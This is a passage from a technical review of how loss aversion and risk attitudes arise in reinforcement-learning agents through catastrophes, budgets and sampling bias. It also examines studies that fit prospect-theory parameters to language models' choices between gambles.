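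In another example, prospects are declining. The safe action subtracts 16, and the risky one has a 40% chance of adding 30 and a 60% chance of subtracting 50, for an average of −18. The catastrophe value is −100,000, and the agent will eventually reach the catastrophe whatever it does. Far from the catastrophe, it takes the safe action, which loses less per step on average. In the last 16 states, a safe step would end the game, so the agent gambles on the 40% chance of escape. Even a short delay is worthwhile because of discounting, since postponing a loss of 100,000 by one step reduces its present value by 5,000. The agent gambled in the states nearest the catastrophe in all 69 declining environments that Chen tested.

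This reversal resembles people's tendency to be cautious with gains and gamble with losses. The agent and its objective stay the same, and the only change is whether its prospects are improving or worsening.

Suppose an observer ignores the catastrophe and fits a formula with loss aversion λ but no curvature or probability weighting. In the growing environment, the gamble is worth 15.6 − 10.5λ and the safe action is worth 1, so refusing the gamble implies λ is above 1.39. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.86 in the declining environment.

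| Prospects | Position | Optimal choice | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Nearest 30 states | Safe | λ above 1.39 |
| Growing | Further away | Gamble | λ below 1.39 |
| Declining | Nearest 16 states | Gamble | λ below 0.86 |
| Declining | Further away | Safe | λ above 0.86 |

No single value of λ fits the agent's behavior in the growing environment, but an observer who saw the agent only when it was close to ruin would have no reason to doubt that it was loss-averse.

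### The loss-sensitivity ratio

Chen measures the asymmetry between losses and gains with a ratio, written here as L:

L(S) = [V(S) − V(S − l)] / [V(S + w) − V(S)]

The numerator is the value the agent loses when the gamble fails, and the denominator is the value it gains when the gamble succeeds. In growing environments, L peaks near the point where the agent switches from safe to risky, then settles at a constant as S increases.

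To find that constant, start far from the catastrophe, where the agent always gambles. Its value there approaches V∞, the average reward of a gamble divided by 1 − d. Let u(S) = V∞ − V(S) be the shortfall that remains because ruin is still possible. The average rewards cancel out of the Bellman equation, leaving

u(S) = d·[ p·u(S + w) + (1 − p)·u(S − l) ]

Now suppose that each win multiplies the shortfall by a number z between 0 and 1. If r is the size of the loss divided by the size of the win, each loss multiplies the shortfall by z^(−r). Substituting these and dividing by u(S) gives an equation with exactly one solution for z between 0 and 1:

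d·[ p·z + (1 − p)·z^(−r) ] = 1

A loss lowers V by u·(z^(−r) − 1) and a win raises it by u·(1 − z). The long-run ratio is therefore

L = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

When wins and losses are the same size, r is 1 and L simplifies to 1/z. With a win probability of 0.65 and a discount factor of 0.95, the equation for z becomes 0.6175·z² − z + 0.3325 = 0. Its solution below 1 is 0.467, so L is 2.14. A win removes 53% of the shortfall, and a loss increases it by 114%.

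The result is close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, but this depends on choosing a win probability of 0.65. At the same discount factor, L is 1.55 for a win probability of 0.55 and 4.34 for 0.80. With the win probability kept at 0.65, L also changes with the discount factor d, from 2.66 when d is 0.85 to 1.92 when d is 0.99. Chen describes L as falling towards 1 as the odds become even, but the formula gives 1.38 for even odds when d is 0.95.

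Chen solved the Bellman equation numerically for 495 combinations of parameters. In the 343 growing environments, the formula matched the long-run ratios with an R² of 0.999 and a median error of 0.14%. Since the formula follows from the model's assumptions, this agreement mainly confirms the derivation. Unequal payoffs accounted for little of the effect. They contributed a median of 4.6% of the amount by which L exceeded 1 when losses were 25% larger than wins, and 13.9% when losses were twice as large.

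L is a property of the value function V, and Chen warns against reading it as an estimate of the psychological λ. The two can differ greatly. In the symmetric case with wins and losses of 10, a safe gain of 1 and a catastrophe value of −100, L is about 2.14 at S = 100. But a loss there subtracts 10 from the reward and lowers V by less than 0.1, so the agent's choices are almost perfectly risk-neutral and an observer would estimate λ at close to 1.

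Lowering the discount factor d can raise the ratio L while making the agent more willing to gamble. In the growing example with wins of 24 and losses of 30, L is 2.23 when d is 0.95 and about 29 when d is 0.1. Yet at 0.1 the agent gambles in every state, because it gives little weight to the future, including its own ruin.

V also differs in shape from prospect theory's subjective value function. Far from the catastrophe, V is a constant minus an exponentially shrinking term, so it has constant absolute risk aversion, like the training target for the risk-averse language models, and no kink at the agent's current position. The ratio of 2.14 for gains and losses of 10 therefore falls to 1.08 for gains and losses of 1, whereas a true λ would be the same at both stakes.

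Chen also tested whether an agent could learn these values without knowing the transition probabilities. A tabular Q-learning agent trained for 500,000 episodes, starting with optimistic estimates and choosing at random half the time so that it kept trying both actions. Its learned values correlated with the optimal ones at 0.98 in the growing example and 1.00 in the declining one. Chen then added random noise to the agent's movements, with a standard deviation of up to half the size of a loss. The long-run ratio changed by at most 0.41% when the noise affected only the safe action, and fell by up to 9.6% when it affected the risky one.

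The model is deliberately narrow, with one resource, two actions and one catastrophic boundary. It does not cover probability weighting or framing. Chen did not test deep networks. Chen claims only that a catastrophe is sufficient to produce these patterns, and does not argue that it explains why people are loss-averse.

### Limited budgets and deadlines

A catastrophe can also encourage gambling in an agent with good prospects, if the agent does not bear the full cost of failure and has little time left. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents with a budget b that rises and falls with their rewards. An agent whose budget reaches zero has to stop. It cannot lose more than it has, so a reward of −100 costs an agent with a budget of 10 only 10. The value of a policy with a given number of rounds left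 is

v(b) = E[ max(−b, R) ] + Σ P(b′)·v(b′)

Here R is the next reward. The sum runs over the positive budgets b′ the agent might have afterwards, and v(b′) is calculated with one fewer round left. The first term encourages gambling because it caps losses. The second encourages caution because an agent that runs out of budget earns nothing more.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the balance depends on the budget and the number of rounds left. An agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral, and the budget it needs for this shrinks as the last round approaches. An agent with a small budget can prefer the action with the best chance of survival when many rounds are left, because even a small improvement in that chance protects many future rewards. When few rounds are left, it can prefer the action with the best upside, however bad the downside.

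The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction runs out, the user leaves. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
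| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant gives the extremely detailed answer, even though the moderate one has the highest average reward. With the same budget and 200 rounds left, it asks for more detail and builds up satisfaction slowly. The assistant is maximising its expected total reward in both cases, but an observer who fitted λ to the uncapped rewards would infer a λ below 0.17 from the first choice and above 4 from the second.

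The researchers found the same general pattern in a randomly generated problem with ten actions. They also solved a gambling game in which a player with $1 chooses each round between a sure gain of $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. The player has a reason to gamble only because losses are capped. With three rounds left, the player should gamble first, for an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 after taking the sure gain first. With ten rounds left, the player should take the sure gain first.

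The researchers then described this game to five commercial language models, without training them on it. All five chose the safe option when there were ten rounds. With three rounds, the three models that reason at length before answering (OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) gambled, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played safe. When told to answer quickly, the three reasoning models also played safe. If the observer's formula leaves out the cap, this extra caution looks like stronger loss aversion. A simpler interpretation is that the models compared the averages of the two options without working through the later rounds.

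Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this test as an illustration and do not claim statistical significance. The models' written reasoning is another reason for caution. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro capped its losses at the money it had in the three-round game but counted the full $10 loss in the ten-round game, although the rules were the same. It made the optimal choice both times, so the inconsistency was visible only in its reasoning.

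### Bad early luck

An agent can also look risk-averse in an environment with no catastrophe and no budget because of how it gathers information. If it avoids an option after bad luck, it never corrects its low estimate of that option. This affects risky options most, because their early results are the most likely to mislead. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The same process may have made the bandit player with β = 0 slightly risk-averse.

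Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that an agent can undervalue an option even if it doesn't avoid it altogether. Suppose the option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more otherwise, and averages all the draws. After a first average of +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. After a first average of −1, it is −2/3, because one new draw dilutes the early result less than ten do. Across all possible starts, the final average has a mean of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 5, the mean falls to −0.705. A learner that compared this option with a sure payment of 0 would usually choose the payment because of how it sampled, even if it were risk-neutral.

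Bayesian learning, which correctly combines observations with prior beliefs, does not fully remove the problem. Denrell proves that when the payoffs and the prior are both normally distributed, and good first impressions lead to more sampling, most Bayesian learners end up with an estimate below the prior mean. The estimates are still unbiased on average, because a minority of learners have high ones. An observer who studied one such agent would therefore be more likely than not to find it pessimistic.

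Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove a stronger result for ε-greedy, a standard learning algorithm that usually picks the action with the best average payoff so far and occasionally picks one at random. Suppose a safe action always pays 0 and a risky one pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the rate of random choices shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring, the probability that it picks the safe action approaches 1.

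The proof tracks the running total of the risky action's payoffs. While the total is positive, the algorithm takes the risky action at nearly every step, so the total keeps changing and soon falls below zero. Once it is negative, the algorithm takes the risky action only when it explores, so the total can stay negative for a very long time. The chance that such a total remains positive through n risky choices is about 1/√(πn), or 5.6% for n = 100. In a simulation where the risky action had a slightly higher mean than the safe one, the preference for the safe action still lasted a long time.

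Haupt and Narayanan also show that the preference disappears when they change the learning rule. One version divides each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing that action, which gives more weight to payoffs from unlikely actions. With enough exploration, this restores risk neutrality between two actions. Another version adds a bonus to the estimate of any action that the algorithm has rarely tried, and works for any number of actions if the bonus is large enough. Neither version changes how the algorithm values gains or losses, so the original preference came from how it collected and averaged its data. Unbiased estimates were not enough to make the choices risk-neutral. Dividing each payoff by the full probability, rather than by its square root, removed the bias but made the algorithm risk-seeking in simulations.

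Denrell shows in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) that the same process can produce risk seeking when an option usually pays a little more than its average but occasionally brings a large loss. For example, an option with a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −9 has a mean of 0, but after five tries 59% of learners have seen only gains, which gives them good reason to continue. In *Learning Explanation of Prospect Theory*, Denrell also suggests that the S-shaped subjective value function may come from a learning algorithm that aims to predict accurately and accounts for how reliable its observations are.

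Some field evidence supports the sampling account in people. Denrell's overview, *Hot Stove Effect*, cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin in which managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. However, the same pattern would appear if the bad experience had changed the managers' preferences.

### Changing the environment to find the cause

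These mechanisms can all produce the refusals that an observer would attribute to λ. For example, three agents might repeatedly turn down Chen's growing gamble (a 65% chance of +24 and a 35% chance of −30) in favour of a sure +1. The first has λ = 2.25 built into its rewards and would refuse the gamble in any environment. The second is risk-neutral but close to a catastrophe. The third is risk-neutral but had bad luck the first few times it gambled. Because they make the same choices, the same λ fits all three and predicts their next refusal equally well. Changing the environment can distinguish them, though more data from this one may never do so.

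| Change | Agent with λ = 2.25 | Agent near a catastrophe | Agent with bad early luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the catastrophe far away | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| Lower the discount factor to 0.1 | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| Show what refused gambles would have paid | Refuses | Refuses | Gambles |

The table assumes that each agent keeps what it has learned and has time to adjust. The last row relies on the prediction in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* that information about forgone payoffs increases risk taking, which Denrell describes as consistent with experiments on people. If the agent sees every payoff, an unlucky start no longer stops it from correcting its estimate. Slower learning should also help, since Denrell and March find that the bias against risky options shrinks when adaptation is slow or imprecise. Another check is to train several copies of the agent with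 different random seeds, because bad luck will affect some copies more than others, while λ and the catastrophe affect them all.

The severity of the catastrophe helps explain the agent's behaviour, as does its distance. If the catastrophe had a value of 0 instead of −100, the second agent would do better to gamble when one step away from it, because gambling would be worth about 37 and walking to safety about 30. The long-run ratio L would stay the same, so a researcher who tracked only L would miss the change in behaviour.

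Tests on a trained network need more care, because a network that learned to be cautious near a catastrophe may remain cautious after researchers remove the catastrophe, especially if nothing in its inputs shows the change. Retraining the network in the new environment would show whether the catastrophe caused the caution, while testing it without retraining would show which features of a situation it now responds to. A network could learn caution from a catastrophe and then apply it everywhere, as an agent with a built-in loss-aversion parameter λ would.

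An observer could instead include the catastrophe in the model and fit λ to the agent's long-run value, as inverse reinforcement learning allows. This would prevent the most obvious mistake, because λ = 1 would then explain the second agent's refusals. But so would higher values, since a loss-averse agent would also play safe near the catastrophe. The observer would still need choices made further from it to rule those values out.

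People can use λ to summarise an agent's behaviour without claiming to know its cause, as long as the conditions stay the same and they report those conditions along with λ. Anyone using λ to decide how to change the behaviour also needs to know the cause, because the right change depends on it.

In its last round, the AI assistant would still give the extremely detailed answer if an engineer increased the penalty for a very dissatisfied user, perhaps from −100 to −1,000, because with a budget of 10 it would still lose only 10. An engineer who thought the assistant chose that answer because it cared too little about losses would make this change. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that penalties are ineffective in this situation and that designers have to reward outcomes that the harmful action cannot produce. Here, the reward for asking for more detail would have to rise from 1 to above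 9.

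## Fitting prospect theory to language models' choices

A language model that reads about a gamble has no balance that could run out and receives no payoff. Its choices come from being trained to predict text, imitate example answers, produce answers that people prefer and, for many recent models, solve problems with checkable solutions through reinforcement learning. Except in models that researchers deliberately trained to be risk-averse, nobody put a risk attitude into the training objective. A λ fitted to the other models' choices therefore describes their behaviour rather than their training objective.

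### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

For *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (February 2026), Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were commercial, seven were open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, and six were versions of Olmo 3 saved partway through its training. The models came out between late 2024 and late 2025.

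All the questions came from three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

In a second version of each pair, the amounts were losses. Some questions stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same odds. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and asked for an answer alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered all 324 resulting questions ten times. No question combined a possible gain with a possible loss.

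### Reasoning models and conversational models

The commercial models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their developers trained to reason at length, chose much like an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected value. Their correlations with this agent ranged from 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models. The open models split the same way.

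Neither group chose like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's correlation with the expected-value agent was only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles where people tend to depart from expected value.

Swapping the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Conversational models were also more sensitive than people to whether the amounts were gains or losses, which Ge and colleagues found surprising. Their measure may explain this, because it counts a chooser as consistent if its preference reverses when gains become losses. A risk-neutral agent does this in pair 2, where it gambles for the gain and accepts the sure loss. The classic human pattern described by prospect theory, taking the sure gain and gambling on the loss, is also a reversal, so it gets a perfect score for consistency.

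### The fitted parameters

The study's main fit has four parameters: risk curvature, probability weighting γ, and separate choice sensitivities for gains and losses, each between 0.01 and 1,000. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for stated odds and the second is for histories. The last column shows the correlation between predicted and actual choice rates.

| Chooser | Risk curvature | γ | Sensitivity, gains | Sensitivity, losses | Correlation |
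|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 / 1.01 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 1,000 / 460 | 802 / 1,000 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 832 / 1,000 | 711 / 346 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.99 | 815 / 147 | 857 / 100 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 / 1.07 | 0.80 / 0.98 | 221 / 4.8 | 244 / 23 | 0.71 / 0.55 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 181 / 11 | 149 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.45 |
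| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 / 1.57 | 0.89 / 0.82 | 27 / 2.6 | 42 / 14 | 0.87 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 / 1.53 | 2.17 / 0.74 | 205 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 39 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.79 / 0.92 | 96 / 7 | 0.01 / 7 | 0.79 / 0.53 |

When the odds are stated, GPT-5.1 and the human sample have almost the same fitted curvature and weighting, although they chose very differently. In the fit, the difference comes from sensitivity, with GPT-5.1 almost perfectly consistent, and people fairly consistent with gains and random with losses.

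A model can have a fitted sensitivity near zero without choosing at random. For example, a model that always takes the first option is predictable, but averaged over both orders it picks each gamble half the time, so its fitted sensitivity is close to zero. No setting of the four parameters can represent its preference for the first option. A similar bias may explain GPT-4.1's value of 0.01 for losses, because all the models gave fairly uniform answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

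The reasoning models' near-perfect correlations are also weaker evidence for prospect theory than they appear. An agent that always takes the higher expected value chooses A in pairs 1 and 2 and B in pair 3, and makes the opposite choices for losses. With γ at 1, any curvature exponent between about 0.73 and 1.24 produces these six choices. So do an exponent of 0.87 with γ at 0.81, which looks like mild risk aversion for gains, and an exponent of 1.33 with γ at 1.16, which looks like risk seeking. The published fits for GPT-5.1 include both. Its main curvature estimate is 0.87, but the 95% interval, from refitting simulated data, is 1.28 to 1.35.

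Fixing one parameter can distort the others. When Ge and colleagues set choice sensitivity to 1 and fitted the rest, the curvature exponent for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.86 to 391. The model chose too consistently for a sensitivity of 1, so fitting its choices required a much larger exponent.

### The same human choices with two sets of parameters

The study also fits the standard version of prospect theory, which has λ and a single choice sensitivity k. In a gamble G with only losses, let S(G) be the sum of each loss raised to the curvature exponent, times its decision weight. The subjective value of the gamble is then −λ · S(G), and the logistic choice rule becomes

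P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kλ · [S(B) − S(A)]))

Choices between losses depend only on the product kλ, so they cannot separate the two parameters. Choices between gains depend on k and not on λ. A fit to both kinds of choice can therefore estimate kλ from the losses and k from the gains, then divide the first by the second to get λ. But this λ only compares how consistently the agent chooses among losses with how consistently it chooses among gains. An agent could be much more consistent among losses than among gains, and so get a high λ, while still accepting a coin flip that wins 101 or loses 100.

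On these gambles, the two versions of the theory are the same model written with different parameters. The sensitivity for gains equals k, and the sensitivity for losses equals kλ. Some of the published fits are consistent with this. For the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with histories, the standard version gives a λ of 0.12, and dividing the other version's loss sensitivity (0.82) by its gain sensitivity (7) gives the same value.

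For the human choices with stated odds, the two versions gave very different results:

| Quantity | Version with λ | Version with two sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| Risk curvature | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Probability weighting (γ) | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity for gains | 0.49 | 96 |
| Sensitivity for losses | 32 (0.49 × 66) | 0.01 |
| λ, or the ratio that replaces it | 66 | 0.0001 |
| Mean squared error | 0.004 | 0.004 |
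| Correlation with choices | 0.67 | 0.79 |

One version describes people who barely notice the size of a prize and weigh losses 66 times as heavily as gains. The other describes people whose value function has ordinary curvature and who barely react to losses. The two versions have equal mean squared errors, but the second has a higher correlation.

The values in the first version are also implausible. With γ at 0.13, the weighting function gives a 20% chance less weight than a 10% chance. In the loss version of pair 2, these parameters imply that practically everyone gambles, while the other set implies an even split. The two errors could be equal only if the fit was measured without this question, or if one of the published values is wrong.

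Ge and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the confounding of λ and choice sensitivity. But once gains and losses are fitted together, the two versions can make the same predictions, apart from the limits on the parameters. More likely, the six questions with stated odds contain too little information to determine four parameters, so the two searches ended in different places. Pooling the answers of 360 people adds to the problem, because if half of them firmly prefer one option and half the other, the pooled answers look like those of one person choosing at random. Ge and colleagues advise reading the parameters as a descriptive summary, mainly for broad comparisons, and do not claim that they reveal a mechanism.

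### Histories instead of stated odds

Earlier research found that people often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. The language models did too when histories replaced stated odds. All the commercial models became less like the expected-value agent. The shift was mostly moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Most open reasoning models also changed sharply. The larger ones shifted more than the smaller ones but stayed closer to the expected-value agent. People, in contrast, became more like the expected-value agent.

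The fits mostly show this change as a drop in consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5's sensitivity for gains fell from 221 to 4.8. GPT-4.1 went from choosing seemingly at random among losses to doing so among gains, so the ratio that stands in for λ rose from about 0.00005 to 3,900. A user told either ratio would badly misjudge the model in the other format.

The payoff frequencies in a short history can also differ from the odds behind it. In pair 1, the expected values differ by 0.36, but the difference between the averages of two 20-payoff histories has a standard deviation of about 15, so the worse option will often have the higher average. The histories also contained many different frequencies, while the questions with stated odds repeated the same three pairs. Some of the change in the fitted parameters may come from this difference in the gambles. The hot stove effect, in which bad early luck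 stops an agent from learning more, cannot explain the change because the models did not choose which options to sample.

The amount of text does not seem to be the obstacle. A list of 100 payoffs is a small fraction of what these models can read at once, and many models' choices were closer to the expected-value agent's when the list had 100 payoffs than when it had 20.

### Which part of training matters

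Some of the open models come in two variants from the same family, which allows closer comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the conversational variant, had a sensitivity of 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses with stated odds. The variant trained on mathematics had sensitivities of 1,000 and 403, and the mean squared error of the fit fell from 0.030 to 0.001. Qwen3-30B and Olmo 3 showed similar contrasts. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

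Published checkpoints of Olmo 3 cover three later stages of training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the preference or reinforcement stages. With stated odds, the curvature of the 7-billion-parameter conversational variant was 0.88 at all three checkpoints. That of the reasoning variant rose only from 1.27 to 1.33 after preference optimisation and did not change after reinforcement learning.

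The 7-billion-parameter reasoning variant is an exception in the results for histories. The correlation between its fitted and actual choices rose from 0.61 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.96 after preference optimisation and 1.00 after reinforcement learning. The larger reasoning variant showed no such steady rise, so the finding of no systematic effect still holds, but the later training stages can matter for a particular model.

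The split most likely comes from supervised fine-tuning. The conversational 7-billion-parameter model started from the fine-tuned reasoning model, so further training on ordinary instructions appears to have undone the reasoning model's expected-value choices. This may be because a reasoning model works through a calculation before it answers, while a conversational model told to reply with a letter does not. The two variants might then differ in how much they calculate rather than in how they value losses. This would match the results of Jarne Ornia and colleagues' gambling game, in which reasoning models lost their advantage when told to answer quickly.

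### Asking for an explanation changes the choice

Most conversational models chose more like the expected-value agent when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a mathematical explanation often gave worse results than asking for one sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, as both kinds of request moved it away from expected value. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without mathematical training writes more when asked for mathematics but doesn't reason any better.

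Four of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the conversational models, and the larger Qwen and Olmo reasoning models changed noticeably when asked for mathematics. The study's summary that reasoning models are insensitive to explanations is therefore true of most but not all of them.

The wording of the request makes the cause hard to identify. The request was for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, and a language model produces its text in order. An explanation that comes after the letter cannot have influenced the choice, although the request for one could have. Reasoning that the model writes before the letter can influence the choice. Ge and colleagues did not test the two orders separately or ask their human participants for explanations.

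Asking a model to explain its choices can change them, which makes it harder to check a fitted parameter against the model's own account. Parameters fitted to answers given without explanations may not describe the choices that the model explains.

### Four studies with different results

Other studies of language models appear to conflict. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) concludes that prospect theory emerges in these models. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley and colleagues, 2025) finds that GPT-4o is risk-neutral. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg) reports that models rate gains as more intense than losses but show little loss aversion when they choose. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a fitted curvature slightly below the human value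 for a model that collects points near a simulated predator.

| Study | Models and release years | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024); o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without extended reasoning (2025) | Written scenarios with three options of equal expected value | Framing effects in some scenarios, reversed in others; no parameters fitted |
| Hartley and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo (2023), GPT-4o (2024) | Naming the certainty equivalent of a gamble | GPT-4o close to risk-neutral |
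| *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* | Nine chat and reasoning models (2024 to 2026); Llama 3.1 405B without post-training (2024) | Rating outcomes, then choosing between a gamble and a sure amount | λ between 0.88 and 1.59 in the nine post-trained models |
| Okada and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, tuned to follow instructions (2024) | Learning the risk of an attack by trial and error | Curvature 0.65, against 0.74 in people |

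None of these studies covers a model released after June 2026, so their numbers may not apply to newer ones.

### When the story decides

GPT-4o gave opposite results in two of the studies. In Payne's championship scenario, it switched almost completely from the safest option to the riskiest when its team was behind, a framing effect of 1.84 on a scale with a maximum of 2. But in the study by Hartley and colleagues, it priced gambles close to their expected value.

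The tasks could explain this. Hartley and colleagues asked for the smallest acceptable amount and told the model to think step by step, which encourages it to calculate the expected value. Payne offered three options with the same expected value: a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points. Calculating the expected value gives the model no reason to prefer any of them, so the story can determine its choice.

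The choices in the championship story can be explained without a prospect-theoretic value function. When the game is tied, a guaranteed half-point lead is enough to win. When the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, playing safe almost guarantees defeat, which is the reason GPT-4o gave for its gamble. A risk-neutral agent that cared only about winning would have good reason to play safe when tied and little reason to when far behind.

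The other scenarios varied widely. In a career scenario, the five models chose the safe option 87% of the time when the story was about losses and 42% of the time when it was about gains, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts. A business merger scenario showed almost no overall difference between losses and gains. Two confrontations over territory and shipping followed the predicted direction. But the models picked the most aggressive option only once in 720 decisions across three English geopolitical scenarios, compared with 12 times in 245 in a French translation of one of the three. Payne treats this variety as evidence that models learn context-dependent biases from human language. That may be right, but a λ or curvature fitted to one of these scenarios would fail on the others.

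Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 a purely symbolic version, and both called the options equivalent every time. However, o3's written reasoning treats the value function as linear by definition, which suggests that the problem specified risk neutrality. If it did, the models solved the problem correctly as stated, and their answers are not evidence about their own risk attitudes.

The equal expected values may also explain why Payne found no systematic difference between models with and without extended reasoning, while Ge and colleagues found a large one. Careful calculation can settle the choice in Ge and colleagues' gambles, where one option always has a higher expected value, but not in Payne's scenarios, where the options tie. o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of military decisions but still took more risks in some of the stories about losses.

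### Ratings, choices and prices

Marks and Vollberg included the mixed gambles missing from the study by Ge and colleagues. They asked each model how it would feel about winning or losing amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated one amount at a time, eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more intensely than losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway down. The ratings rose very steeply at first and then flattened, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37.

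Most of this disappeared when two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the whole set in a single prompt, where they could compare amounts. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and neither model still favoured gains. The version of Llama 3.1 without post-training had also rated gains more intensely than losses, so training on human preferences is unlikely to be the only cause of the asymmetry. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have learned it from human language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones.

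When fitted to choices, λ was close to 1 for most models. For GPT-5-nano it was between 1.005 and 1.04, which is statistically above 1, but a rule for breaking ties could explain this. Most of the models took the sure option when it had the same expected value as the gamble. The smallest ratio between two different amounts in this study is about 1.11. If there is no curvature, an agent that accepts every coin flip with a larger gain than loss, and refuses ties, therefore fits any λ between 1 and 1.11 even if it puts no extra weight on losses.

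*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* also tested whether the ratings could predict the choices. A choice model built from each simulated participant's own ratings did not reliably outperform models based on money alone. A language model's answer about how a loss would feel is therefore a poor substitute for observing its choices. Marks and Vollberg add that the result does not prove that ratings and choices draw on separate values, because a choice, unlike a single rating, always involves a comparison.

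Prices for gambles with only losses cannot identify λ, because λ multiplies both the value of the certainty equivalent c and the value of the gamble, and so cancels. Hartley and colleagues therefore used mixed gambles to estimate λ. They suspect that an earlier study by Ross and colleagues did not use them, because its estimates of λ were much less precise than those of the other parameters. Hartley and colleagues began their search at the 1992 human medians, including a λ of 2.25. If their gambles had contained no information about λ, the estimate could have stayed near 2.25 and made the model look human.

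### Personas and fitted parameters

A few sentences in the prompt can change the prospect theory parameters fitted to the same model's choices. Hartley and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone with a given personality. Higher openness to experience went with a higher exponent for gains (a correlation of 0.63) and a lower λ (−0.55), while higher agreeableness went with a lower λ (−0.68). For openness, this roughly matches research on people. GPT-4-Turbo's exponents instead fell as openness rose. No personality made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains.

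Okada and colleagues found an even wider range in Llama 3.3. Their agents chose among nine locations, where location L was worth L² points and an attack took away 10. Attacks were more likely at more valuable locations, and the agents had to learn the risk over 120 rounds. Without a persona, the average curvature exponent was 0.65, compared with 0.74 for 764 people, and the agents varied about half as much as people did. Across personas, the average ranged from 0 to 1.46. The two most cautious personas never left the first location, so their fitted exponent of 0 reflects a complete lack of variation in their choices.

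The model in this study has no λ, so its fitted curvature also reflects any extra weight on losses. With an exponent of 0.65, the ratio of the 81-point prize to the 10-point loss shrinks from 8.1 to about 3.9. A model with no curvature would need a λ of about 2.1 to match that reduction, but only about 1.4 for the 25-point prize. Okada and colleagues also fixed choice sensitivity at 5 for every agent, so the remaining parameters reflect differences in consistency as well.

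The resulting label can be misleading. Okada and colleagues call one persona "averse" because its fitted exponent was 0.33, but its text is close to a definition of risk neutrality. It tells the agent that the best choice has the highest average payoff and that it should weigh gains and losses evenly. In the main experiment, agents with this persona earned 7.7 points per round when playing alone, while agents told to lean towards the bolder option earned 14.7. The "averse" agents had failed to find the choices with the highest average payoff. The fit represents this failure as a dislike of risk, but the agents may have misjudged the risk of attack or stopped exploring too soon.

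## Risk preferences inside the network

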